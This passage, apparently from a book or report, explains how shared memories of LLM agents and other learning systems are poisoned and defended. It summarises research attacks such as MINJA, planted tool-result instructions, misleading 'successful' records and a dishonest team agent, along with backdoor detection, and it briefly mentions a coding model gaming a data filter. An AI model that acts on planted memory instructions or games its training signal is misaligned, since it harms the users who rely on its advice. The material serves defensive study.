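The simplest attack puts a false record into the memory. Some versions require permission to edit the memory directly, but MINJA, which Dong and colleagues presented in 2025, needs only ordinary queries. The attacker asks questions that contain a plausible but false instruction, and the agent saves its own answers as experience. Each further query leaves out more of the instruction, until the agent stores a short record that looks like normal work. When another user asks a similar question, the agent may retrieve that record and repeat the error.

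In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) cite reported results for the MINJA attack, in which over 95% of injections succeeded and over 70% of attacks produced the wrong answer on most datasets. They considered the conditions behind these results idealized, partly because the memory held little besides the injected records. They tested the attack on an agent that looks up health records for hospital staff, who all share its memory. The attacker tried to make questions about one patient return another patient's data, which could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

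With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

The system retrieved the three records whose spelling was closest to the new question. When the memory started out empty, it could retrieve only the attacker's records. When the memory already held legitimate records, these mostly displaced the attacker's with GPT-4o-mini, and the injection rate fell from 100% to 27%. With Llama, the false records were still injected almost every time, but the model followed the correct examples instead. Legitimate records can therefore protect an agent by taking up the places in its instructions and by showing it what a normal answer looks like.

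The experiment covered only one pair of patients, so the exact rates may not carry over to other cases. An attack's success probably depends less on the size of the memory than on how many legitimate records resemble the question. Suppose a memory holds 10,000 legitimate records, none of them on some rare topic, and the system retrieves the three closest. Three false records on that topic would take all three places while making up only 0.03% of the memory. The same weakness let eight false reports close the bridge when the rest of the fleet was reporting from other roads. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called AgentPoison that succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the data poisoned, although its attacker could write to the data store directly.

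### One message, many sessions

A false record can keep affecting an agent long after the attack. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 155 series of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each run, they added an attacker's instruction to a single result from one of the agent's tools, as if the agent had read it in a document or message. The agent then continued with ordinary tasks, starting each with a fresh context and whatever its memory system retrieved.

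The table covers the 93 series that stayed within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. All figures are shares of the tasks that followed the one with the poisoned result. The last column gives the results after another model had repeatedly rewritten the instruction to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Retrieval of the instruction | Agent acts on it | Agent acts on it, optimized wording |
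|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction in some form in at least about 98% of runs. Mem0 did so in 61%, possibly because it extracts selected facts from a session and drops the rest. Graphiti's low figures were due to retrieval. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short facts that did not include the instruction. An operator who judged safety by what the memory contains would have missed this difference.

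Before the optimization, agents acted on the instruction in only about a quarter of the tasks for which the system retrieved it, and less often with Mem0.

Poisoned records can also multiply. When an agent carries out the attacker's instruction, the system stores a record of that session, and the instruction now looks like established practice. With A-MEM, although the attacker had sent only one message, 40% of the tasks that retrieved the poison received at least one of these later copies, and 63% did with the optimized wording. This is a feedback loop like the one that arises when a photo-tagging program learns from its own tags, except that it needs no retraining.

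A long legitimate history weakened the attack, as it had in the hospital test. Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 50 earlier conversations and then mixed all four kinds of work. With every system, agents acted on the instruction less often than in the same mixture without the history, and with Letta they never did. With Memora they acted on it in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the runs. Whether that counts as protection depends on the instruction, because even a single payment to the wrong account does damage.

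### Why success is not enough

Learning only from tasks that succeeded removes many bad records, but agents can still learn the wrong lesson from the record of a successful task.

Suppose the delivery company gives its vans AI agents with a shared memory and counts a trip as successful if the parcel arrives the same day. One day, roadworks delay traffic on the bridge by 30 minutes, so an agent takes the detour, which adds only 10. The record is accurate and the trip was a success. A model then turns the record into a rule to avoid the bridge, leaving out the roadworks.

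On an ordinary day the delay at the bridge is 4 minutes, so the detour costs an extra 6. If there are roadworks on a fraction q of days, the average saving per trip from always taking the detour is

20q − 6(1 − q)

minutes. This is positive only if q is above 23%. With roadworks on 5% of days, the rule wastes 4.7 minutes per trip. The parcels still arrive the same day, so each of these trips counts as another success and appears to confirm the rule. Selective observation makes matters worse, because no agent crosses the bridge and records how quick it was.

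The filter shows that an action was compatible with success in that trip's conditions. To generalize safely, the system would also need information on which conditions mattered and how the alternatives would have turned out, but a record of one success rarely contains either.

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turns this gap into an attack. The attacker needs no special access beyond being able to submit problems. Each problem comes with an unusual method that solves it correctly but would fail on most ordinary problems. The agent could draw many different lessons from a correct solution alone, so the attacker adds a warning that something terrible will happen if the agent does not use the method. The warning makes the agent more likely to turn a special case into a high-priority rule. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the solution, and the warning is hypothetical.

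Wang and colleagues tested the attack with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, an agent product. The agent solved 96% of mathematics problems without memory, 98.9% with a clean memory and 28.6% with a poisoned one. On medical questions, accuracy fell from 93.1% with a clean memory to 69.4% with a poisoned one. On tasks that involved software tools, accuracy fell only from 100% to 96.5%, but the average number of steps rose from 1.3 to 3.1, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the harm.

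Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable to poisoning. In their mathematics tests, poisoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by 70 percentage points and the older GPT-4o's by 51 to 54, depending on the agent framework. In the medical tests, however, GPT-5.4 lost 24 points and GPT-4o lost 41 to 44. The two models also ran in different frameworks, so these results don't establish whether more capable agents are more vulnerable.

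*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses no warnings. The attacker selects genuine successful records from several different kinds of task, in which some behaviour was appropriate and clearly affected the result, and adds notes that credit the behaviour with the success. Because the records show the same behaviour succeeding in many settings, the model that distills a skill from them tends to drop the conditions under which the behaviour was appropriate. The paper reports an attack success rate of 95.71%, while every record remained correct and passed verification. However, the attacker in this study could choose which records the system learned from and attach notes to them, which an ordinary user usually cannot do.

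The same study suggests that filters do stop cruder attacks. In a preliminary test, the researchers used two earlier methods, SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution, against two systems that distill skills. Of 36 attempts, the systems rejected 24 as unsafe and kept only part of the intended behaviour in nine. The other three produced the complete behaviour, all with SkillJack. PoisonedEvolution failed in all 18 of its attempts, but the researchers were proposing a rival method, so their test may understate its effectiveness.

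Checking each record separately can also fail because agents can learn something harmful from a combination of harmless experiences. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack based on this, EvoBreak, which uses several tasks and experiences that each look benign individually.

Defences that learn security rules from past attacks can overgeneralize too. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that a single poisoned episode led one such defence to block legitimate work, cutting success on the affected requests from 100% to 36%.

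### Rules that outlive their sources

If the delivery company deletes the record of the roadworks trip, the rule to avoid the bridge remains, because it is a separate text that may contain no link to the trip. Distillation can also make a doubtful claim look more certain. Lin and colleagues note in their survey that a distilled lesson may gain priority in retrieval and appear more authoritative. They describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it.

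The survey's best evidence on deletion comes from a study by Shang and colleagues, in which agents distilled new skills from their work over several rounds. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill that descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. The agents had used the harmful skills in their work and then distilled new skills from that work.

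If every new skill influences two more in the next round, one harmful skill will have 62 descendants after five rounds. Shang and colleagues could remove every descendant because their test assumed perfect knowledge of which skills came from which. A real operator would have to record this ancestry from the start.

### A dishonest member of a successful team

Pooling records from teams of agents gives attackers another way to poison a shared memory, because a team's success can make everything its members wrote seem credible. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this with teams of three agents, one of them malicious, that debated each question for two rounds. The malicious agent could not edit the memory, but it knew which questions were coming and had a specific wrong answer it wanted the team to give to a later one.

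The malicious agent helped the team solve an earlier question and added a false claim about the later one to its response. It worded the claim to avoid affecting the current answer. The team succeeded, and the system stored the whole discussion as useful experience. When the later question came up, the system retrieved the discussion, and the malicious agent could remind the other agents to apply the claim.

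The attack has to pass through three stages, so its success rate is the product of three rates:

share stored × share of those retrieved × share of those that mislead the team

On MMLU-Pro, a test that requires substantial reasoning, this was 0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380, or 32.5%. The success filter stopped almost nothing, because the team had solved the earlier question. Most failures came in the last stage, probably because the other agents could work out the answer themselves.

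Ahn and Chang ran the main experiments with GPT-5.4 nano, using 100 target questions from each of three tests. The other two tests were TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. The table shows how often the team switched from a correct answer to the attacker's. The first three columns of figures are for a simple memory that stores whole discussions, and the last is for G-Memory, which organizes past experience and retrieves it more selectively.

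| Test | False claim made directly | Poisoned record alone | Record and reminder | Record and reminder, G-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% | 22.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% | 34.2% |
| MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% | 39.5% |

With the simple memory, the poisoned record misled the team far more often than the same claim made directly by an agent, even when the attacker had already left. The other agents can question a colleague's claim, but in the record it looks like something the team has already found useful.

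G-Memory reduced the effect mainly by retrieving poisoned records less often, in 51% to 58% of cases instead of 87% to 100%. It also weakened the advantage of planting the claim in advance. On TruthfulQA with G-Memory, the record alone succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 25.3% for the direct claim. The credibility a claim gains from a successful record therefore depends a good deal on how the memory presents it. Adding an agent to audit the discussions only partly prevented the attack.

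This attacker had considerable advantages. It made up a third of the team, knew the order of the questions and had three chances to plant the claim among the ten preceding questions. In an open service, an attacker would have to guess what other users will ask, although some questions are easy to predict.

### Private and shared memories

A memory can belong to one user or to many, and this determines both who can poison it and whom the poisoning harms. In Yang and colleagues' example of a private memory, an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the false preference might leak all future ones, but only those of that user. The attacker also has to get the email to that user's agent.

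In the hospital test, by contrast, the attacker was another user of the same system and never had to contact the doctor who received the wrong patient's data. Sharing also multiplies the effect of a mistake. The rule to avoid the bridge delays one van by 6 minutes on an ordinary trip, but it delays sixty vans that share it by a total of six hours.

However, a shared memory usually collects legitimate records faster, and these can crowd out false ones. More users also see the advice and might notice a problem. GitHub Copilot's memory falls between the two cases because only the people working on one project share it. Separating memories by user or project limits how far an error can spread but loses some of the benefit of pooling.

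All the attack rates in this section come from researchers' own tests, mostly on standard question sets and simulated tasks. They show what an attacker could achieve under stated conditions, not how often attackers have succeeded against working services. Yang and colleagues cite several threat reports as signs of a practical risk, including a February 2026 Microsoft report on manipulating AI memory for profit. An attempt to plant a memory is easier to document than its effect on later advice, which may appear weeks afterwards in another user's session.

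### Easier to repair than a model

Memories are easier to repair than model weights because people can read and edit most of them. Zhang and colleagues argue in *MemRL* that an operator who has identified polluted records can quickly remove them without losing the valid ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that people can reverse changes to text but cannot precisely roll back changes to a model's weights. For example, a developer who discovers 100 poisoned ratings after training cannot simply delete their effect from the model.

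This is a good reason to prefer written memory where it works equally well, but *MemRL* did not test such a repair, which depends on the operator being able to tell which records are bad. OEP and SkillPoison make this difficult because their records are correct. Automatic inspection may not help much either. Lin, Deng and colleagues sent 40 attacks through the self-update process of Hermes, an open-source agent framework, and its security scanner blocked one.

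Some newer memories are also not stored as text. The survey describes one system that stores what it learns by repeatedly updating a matrix of numbers. To correct a single fact, an operator would first have to find the updates that produced it, which is much the same problem as correcting a trained model.

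## Checking reports before the system learns from them

If a van reports a 60-minute delay at the bridge, the service can check the data, the sender, whether other evidence supports the report, and how the report would change the advice before adding it to the average. Each check depends on something an attacker presumably cannot control, such as the other vans' reports or a set of verified measurements.

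### Format, range and distribution

The simplest checks use only the reported data. A format check requires a number in the delay field, and a range check might reject delays below 0 or above 120 minutes. This range would catch a van that reports a 4-minute delay in seconds, because it sends 240. It would miss the same fault when the delay is 20 seconds, because the van sends 20, which passes as 20 minutes.

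A distribution check compares a whole batch of reports with earlier ones. If 3% of yesterday's reports exceeded 30 minutes and 20% of today's do, something has changed, although the check cannot show whether the cause was the software, the weather or an attack.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper from Google, describes a system that checks data entering machine-learning pipelines for anomalies. Hundreds of product teams used it on several petabytes of data a day. According to the paper, these pipelines tend to keep running when the data take an unexpected form. A routing model that suddenly receives times in seconds instead of minutes will probably train without an error message and give worse advice.

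The operator also has to decide how bad a batch must be to block retraining. Blocking too often keeps an outdated model in use, but blocking too rarely lets a broken one be released. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar et al., 2023) describes this problem at Meta, where models frequently retrain on the latest data and engineering bugs almost always corrupt some of it.

Similar checks exist for text. In their paper on monitoring applications built on language models, Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for unexpected fields, oversized strings and instructions where a tool should have returned only data. They also recommend recording each retrieved document's source and a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals later changes. Looking for instructions works better on the output of a weather service than on a shared memory, where useful records are often instructions themselves, such as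 "keep the version number the same in these three files".

These checks mostly catch honest mistakes, and the 60-minute report passes them. An attacker can find the permitted range by trial and error, and can gradually shift the normal range if it is based on recent reports.

### Phantom vehicles on Waze

The service can next check who sent the report. *Ghost Riders*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, showed how a navigation service can be misled when it does this poorly. Waze estimates traffic from the positions of its users' phones. The researchers wrote software that imitated phones and sent invented positions, and they ran 1,000 phantom vehicles on a single server. To avoid misleading real drivers, they used remote roads in the middle of the night and stopped if a real user came near. On an empty road, one slow phantom was enough to create a traffic jam on the map, which lasted 25 to 30 minutes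 if nobody else drove past.

Real drivers did not always correct the map. From the speeds it displayed, Wang and colleagues inferred that Waze gave extra weight to the majority:

displayed speed = (N₁ × S₁ + N₂ × A) / (N₁ + N₂)

Here N₁ is the number of vehicles in the larger group, S₁ is their speed, N₂ is the number of vehicles in the smaller group, and A is the average speed of all the vehicles. Suppose three phantoms travel at 10 mph and two real cars at 65 mph. The average is 32 mph, but Waze would display 18.8 mph, well below the 40 mph at which it marked a highway as congested. With two phantoms and three real cars, the average is 43 mph, but Waze would display 56.2 mph.

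This rule protects the map from a lone faulty phone, but it helps an attacker who can supply most of the data. A single passing car cleared the false jam around Simon Weckert's handcart. Under this rule, that car would have made almost no difference. Google Maps, the service Weckert used, did not show the researchers' false jams, but it showed, without verifying them, false accidents and roadworks that they had reported to Waze.

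Most ordinary identity checks add only a small cost for attackers, who can buy accounts and phone numbers, pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, and forge device serial numbers. The researchers got past Waze's text-message verification. The underlying problem is that attackers control the phone and the app, so their software can imitate whatever proof the app normally sends.

With device attestation, a protected chip in the phone signs each report with a key that the owner cannot extract. Wang and colleagues considered a related idea, tamper-proof location hardware, but objected that it would be expensive for each user and would work only if every device had it.

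They proposed a co-location test instead. When two phones report being near each other, the server gives one of them a random code to broadcast over Wi-Fi and asks the other to send it back to the server. In trials on a highway at about 65 mph, the second phone received the code 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. A phantom has no radio, so it cannot receive a code from a stranger's phone. The server records each success as a link between two accounts. Phantoms can be linked to each other and to the attacker's real phones, but not directly to anyone else.

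The server then simulates short random walks along the links, starting from a few trusted points such as known public Wi-Fi networks. If one link in 1,000 leads to the attacker's phone, a five-step walk will take such a link about 0.5% of the time, so the walks seldom reach the phantoms. The server scores each account by how often the walks reach it, relative to its number of links, and the phantoms therefore receive low scores.

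Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 genuine users and 1,000 phantoms. When the attacker had one real phone, a randomly chosen phantom scored below a randomly chosen genuine user more than 98.3% of the time, even if that phone had made 50,000 links. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance. Smaller groups of phantoms were harder to detect. When there were only 20, a phantom scored below a genuine user 90% of the time. Small groups matter because eight false reports are enough to close the bridge.

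The simulated users met according to a mathematical model, so a real city might give different results. Because new users have few links and can look like phantoms, the researchers suggest giving them less weight until they have completed a trip. The test shows only that a phone was present, so Weckert's 99 phones, which were real, could have passed it.

Waze said in 2016 that it had added safeguards and that no similar attacks had affected unwitting users, according to Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016). Wang and colleagues decoded the app's new message format within a day and found that their attack still worked. Waze later worked with them on further changes. The changes they describe mainly made it harder to track users, another danger they had found, and none verified that a phone was at the location it reported.

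### Agreement with other vans and with physics

Suppose the 60-minute report came from a genuine van with a valid key. The service can compare it with other vans' reports from the same hour. If those are all close to 4 minutes, the 60-minute report is probably wrong. But the first van to reach an accident will also disagree with the others, so this comparison works best when the service can wait for more reports.

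Physical limits can settle some cases sooner. In *A Data-Centric Anomaly-Based Detection System for Interactive Machine Learning Setups*, Bugeja and Persson describe detectors that use invariants, which are physical relationships between a system's parts. For example, vans on a single-lane bridge must leave in the order they arrived. If one van's record shows it entering at 9:00 and leaving at 10:00, and another's shows it entering at 9:10 and leaving at 9:15, at least one record is false. An attacker would have to falsify several records consistently to avoid the contradiction. Bugeja and Persson note that such checks tend to assume a closed environment in which the operator knows all the parts. If the bridge has a second lane, both records could be true, because the first van may have broken down and the second driven past it.

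Checking a report against others also requires those others to be honest and reasonably independent, and the service may have no such reports late at night or after it has diverted the fleet. Waze let users dismiss an accident report as "not there", but the researchers' fake accounts could endorse one another's reports.

### Testing what a report does

The operator can also train the system with and without a report and see which version is more accurate. Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter, proposed this defence and called it Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It needs trusted reference data, a small set of verified examples that the operator collected independently of the units' reports.

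The operator trains one model on part of the trusted data and a second on the same part plus the candidate report. It then tests both on the remaining trusted data and rejects the candidate if it raises the error by more than a set threshold. The result depends on which trusted examples are used, so the operator repeats the test with different random selections. A calibrated version first measures how much the error changes when examples known to be good are added. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues used this version as a comparison in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, with 20 examples for the baseline, 100 for validation, 50 for calibration and 10 repetitions.

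One report shifts the average more when the baseline is small. Suppose the operator has verified 20 crossings of the bridge with a delay of 4 minutes. Adding the 60-minute report raises the average to 140 / 21, or 6.7 minutes, an error of 2.7 minutes. With 1,000 verified crossings, the same report would raise the average by less than 4 seconds.

Reports that each do little harm can do a lot of harm together. If the service rejects any report that raises the average of the 20 crossings by more than 1 minute, a report of 25 minutes just passes. An attacker can then close the bridge by adding 25 such reports to the sixty honest ones, since (240 + 625) / 85 is 10.2. The test raises the number of false reports needed from eight to 25 but does not stop the attack.

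Baracaldo and colleagues therefore test all the data from one source together. They use provenance, a record of which unit produced a report, when, and through what processing. The operator groups the data by one feature of this record, such as the device or its firmware version, and checks whether the model improves when trained without one of the groups. If one van sent all 25 false reports, adding them to the 20 verified crossings would raise the average to 15.7 minutes, which no sensible threshold would allow. Testing groups is also faster, because with 100 reports per van it requires about one hundredth as many training runs.

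The choice of feature used to group reports matters. If 37 of 60 vans run faulty firmware that adds 10 minutes to each report, the average is 10.2 minutes, and removing any one of the 37 changes it by only about 4 seconds. Removing all the vans with that firmware brings the average back to 4 minutes.

In their first experiment, Baracaldo and colleagues simulated ten honest devices and two dishonest ones. The method needed at least 100 trusted examples to help, and with 380 it was nearly as good as perfect detection. In another test, with 300 trusted examples, it still improved accuracy when attackers controlled 70% of the devices. A dishonest majority would defeat any check that relies on agreement among devices, but this method relies on the trusted data instead.

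They also designed a version for operators without trusted data. It splits each device's data into training and test parts, and judges each device only by the other devices' test data, so that no device can influence its own evaluation. It helped when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it was no better than no defence.

Two devices that supply misleading data can also make each other harder to detect. In a simulation, device A supplied false data that shifted the model, and device B supplied data that only the shifted model would classify correctly. The model was 89% accurate with A's data and 78% without it, so A's data looked genuine. To counter this, the operator can retest all the remaining devices after removing one. With 1,000 vans this could take up to about a million tests instead of 1,000, although testing the most suspicious devices first reduces the work.

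These checks assume that attackers control only some of the sources and cannot forge provenance records. A signature also does not prove a measurement is representative. In one of the paper's examples, a factory releases a harmful chemical beside the air-quality sensors when the air is otherwise clean, so that the model does not learn that the chemical is harmful.

An impact test can detect only the harm that shows up in its reference data. If the trusted crossings all come from other roads, a targeted attack on the bridge does not increase the measured error. The reference data can also be out of date. After a real accident, a test based on yesterday's 4-minute crossings will reject the first accurate reports of it.

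### Traces inside a neural network

A backdoor normally has no effect until its trigger appears, so an impact test on ordinary examples will probably miss it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead looked for traces of poisoned examples inside the network. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before assigning a label. If a trigger reliably predicts a label, training tends to amplify it, so the representations of the poisoned images shift in a common direction.

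The method first trains a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples. For each label, it finds the direction in which the network's representations of the examples vary most around their average. Each example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The operator removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

The operator must also supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every label. If the limit is 250 and there are ten labels, it removes 3,750 examples, at least 3,500 of which are clean if the limit is correct.

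Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images for each of ten labels. In nine of the 16 attacks in their main results, it removed every poisoned image. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but after retraining, the trigger worked on only 2% of test images, down from 74%. The rate for a network trained without poisoned images was 1.2%. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one label, which made the clean images under that label more varied.

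They proved that it can reliably separate the two groups if

D² ≥ 6σ² / ε

D is the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation, σ limits how widely each group is spread, and ε is the poisoned share. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but rarer poison has to stand out more for the guarantee to hold. If the share falls by a factor of 100, D must be ten times as large. The method is therefore less reassuring against attacks that need only a few hundred documents in an enormous dataset.

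The method has a mixed record against later attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images whose representations were close to those of clean ones. The method found no poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers specified which label was poisoned. In *PiDAn* (2022), it removed less than half of the poisoned photographs from one dataset and less than 30% of the poisoned traffic signs from another, and the backdoor survived. Each paper proposed its own attack or defence, so the researchers had some interest in the method doing badly. But *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) found a more general reason for such failures. Although poisoned and clean examples separated inside the network in a range of earlier attacks, an attacker who knows that defenders rely on this can design an attack that reduces the separation.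 The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that the method requires some knowledge of the target label and the share of data that is poisoned, which operators do not have in practice.

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) argues that defenders should actively create conditions that expose poisoned samples instead of relying on traces left by ordinary training. Its method, confusion training, still worked against several attacks designed to evade it. The researchers designed those attacks themselves, so a determined outsider might design more effective ones.

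Researchers still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that process computer code, where attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes their use in federated learning.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines spectral signatures with activation clustering, which divides the examples of each label into two clusters and treats a small cluster as suspicious. Clustering always produces two clusters, even when every example is clean, so the method ignores the smaller cluster if it contains more than 35% of the examples. Flagging only the examples that both methods flag reduces false alarms, but it misses any poison that either method misses.

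### Trust that a unit earns

A service can also weight a report by its sender's record, so that a van whose past reports were accurate counts for more than one that has often been wrong. This works well against a sensor that is always faulty, but less well against an attacker who reports honestly until the service trusts them.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes trust scores for AI agents that share a memory. Each agent starts with a score of 1, and every observed action changes it:

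new trust = old trust + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of earlier observations. The value of δ is 0.01 for consistent writing and −0.02 for a record that contradicts the others, so an agent loses trust faster than it gains it. If the score falls below 0.3, the system stops the agent from writing or deleting records.

The denominator keeps the score of an agent with a long history from changing abruptly, but this also helps an attacker who behaves well at first. If scores cannot exceed 1, a new agent can write about 42 contradictory records before the system blocks it. After 100 good actions it can write about 84, and after 1,000 about 460. An agent can also avoid the block altogether by writing two consistent records to offset each contradictory one, so a third of what it writes could be false indefinitely. Bugeja and Persson mention research on similar on-off attacks, in which a malicious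 device alternates between attacking and behaving normally.

Bhardwaj's tests used a different formula, in which agents start at 0.667 and gain trust through good behaviour. Honest agents reached about 0.95, and an agent that misbehaved from the start fell to 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations, then added contradictory records for another 100, fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If each bad record lowered the score by the same amount, the agent would have crossed the blocking threshold only after about 77 of them. These were the developer's own tests on simulated agents, and real attackers might produce fewer obvious contradictions. For example, the correct but misleading records in the OEP attack might never lower their author's score.

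The same system stores each record's author, how trusted the author was when writing it, and a history of changes. If an agent later proves dishonest, the operator can find everything it wrote. This matters because false records from the agent's trusted period keep their high scores unless somebody lowers them.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if poison is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reports are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the honest reports:

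| | Poisoned | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 9% of the flagged reports are poisoned, so an operator who treats every flagged van as an attacker will usually be wrong. The detector is still useful because removing the flagged reports reduces the poisoned share of the remaining data from 0.1% to 0.005%.

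Published accuracy figures can hide how often a detector's alarms would be wrong when poisoning is rare. Bugeja and Persson report 98% accuracy for a detector of false labels in a system that learns which activity is taking place in a room. They used 600 records, some of them simulated, and poisoned 35% of the training data. If a detector catches 98% of false labels and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, about 96% of its alarms are correct when 35% of the labels are false, but only about 5% of its alarms are correct when 0.1% of the labels are false. They also defined the anomalies by simple rules, such as an update from anyone other than two regular users, which probably made them easier to detect than a real attack.

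A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both will flag about 90 poisoned reports and only 10 honest ones. Detectors that examine the same data rarely have independent errors, so the real improvement will be smaller.

Another option is to focus on groups of reports where poisoning is more common. Suppose 1,000 of the reports come from new accounts, and 50 of the 100 poisoned reports are among them. The original detector would flag about 57 of these 1,000 reports, and about 83% of those flags would be correct. The identity check is therefore useful even when it cannot prove that an account is fake.

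The effect of the five poisoned reports that the detector misses depends on how many other reports they are averaged with. If all five claim a 60-minute delay at the bridge in a busy hour, the average rises to 540 / 65, or 8.3 minutes, and the route stays open. On a quiet night, one such report would be enough to close the route.

### What to do with a flagged report

Deleting all 1,094 flagged reports would remove 1% of the service's honest data. The loss hardly matters if the false alarms are spread evenly, but it can matter a good deal if they are concentrated on unusual roads or conditions. Deletion can also create new incentives. Cursor's coding model learned to send broken requests because the company discarded them. Attackers can also try to get the filter to flag honest units. Baracaldo and colleagues describe how one dishonest device could supply data that makes a legitimate device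 look poisoned.

Giving flagged reports less weight does less harm than deleting them when the flags are wrong. If the service counts each of the eight false reports as a tenth of a report, the average is (240 + 48) / 60.8, or 4.7 minutes, and the attacker would need 73 false reports to close the bridge. If an accident really delays every van by 60 minutes and the service flags all their reports, the equal weights cancel out and the average is still 60 minutes, whereas deleting the reports would leave the service with no data.

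Quarantine means holding a report back until there is more evidence. The service could send one van across the bridge to check, or a new rule in an agent's memory could stay out of use until somebody has tested it. The delay does little harm when a model retrains once a week, but a live traffic warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless.

Human review can correct the detector's mistakes, but at two minutes per report, the 1,094 flagged reports would take more than 36 hours. Reviewers can start with those that would change the advice most. They should also examine a random sample of the reports that passed, since otherwise the operator sees only the reports the detector flagged. But if five of the 98,906 reports that passed are poisoned, reviewers would have to read nearly 20,000 to find one on average. Operators can therefore measure false alarms much more easily than missed poisoned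 reports, which is a good reason to combine reports by a rule that tolerates some undetected bad ones.

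## Combining reports so that a few units cannot steer the result

No check catches every bad report, so the damage also depends on how the service combines the reports that pass. If the service at the bridge takes a plain average, eight false reports of 60 minutes outweigh sixty honest ones. With a 30-minute cap, the attacker needs 19 false reports. If the service uses the median, the middle value of the sorted reports, the attacker needs 60, one for every honest van. Capping and the median are both forms of robust aggregation, which combines reports by a rule that limits how far a minority of them can move the result.

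### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of bad reports that can move its result arbitrarily far. For a plain average it is practically zero, since a single report of 371 minutes closes the bridge and a larger one could produce any average at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove the same for every weighted average in which each report has some weight. ("Byzantine" is computer scientists' term for a participant that may send anything at all.) An attacker who wants the result to be U only has to send

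(U − weighted sum of the other reports) / weight of the attacker's report

A distrusted van given a tenth of the normal weight can therefore still close the bridge by itself if it reports a little over 3,610 minutes. Weights protect the average only if the value a van can report is also limited.

The median has a breakdown point of 50%. No rule that treats all units alike can do better, because an attacker with half of the reports can make a false delay look as well supported as the true one. The trimmed mean removes a fraction β of the reports from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest, so its breakdown point is β, which lies between those of the mean and the median. If β is 10% and the attacker sends six false reports, the service removes all six. If the attacker sends seven, one remains, and that report is enough to close the bridge if it gives a delay of 335 minutes.

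| Rule | False reports of 60 minutes needed | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8 | 0% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 14 | 10% |
| Average with a 30-minute cap | 19 | does not apply |
| Trimmed mean, 25% from each end | 26 | 25% |
| Median | 60 | 50% |

The capped average has no breakdown point because it can never exceed 30 minutes, but 30 minutes is enough to close the bridge. An operator therefore needs to know how far an attacker can move the result as well as whether there is a limit.

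Even the median moves a little. If the honest reports scatter around 4 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, eight high reports among 68 raise the median by about 20 seconds, and forty among 100 raise it by nearly 2 minutes. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that some effect of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose m units each hold n examples, and an attacker controls a share α of the units. For a broad class of learning problems, no method can guarantee an error below roughly

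(1/√n) × (α + 1/√m)

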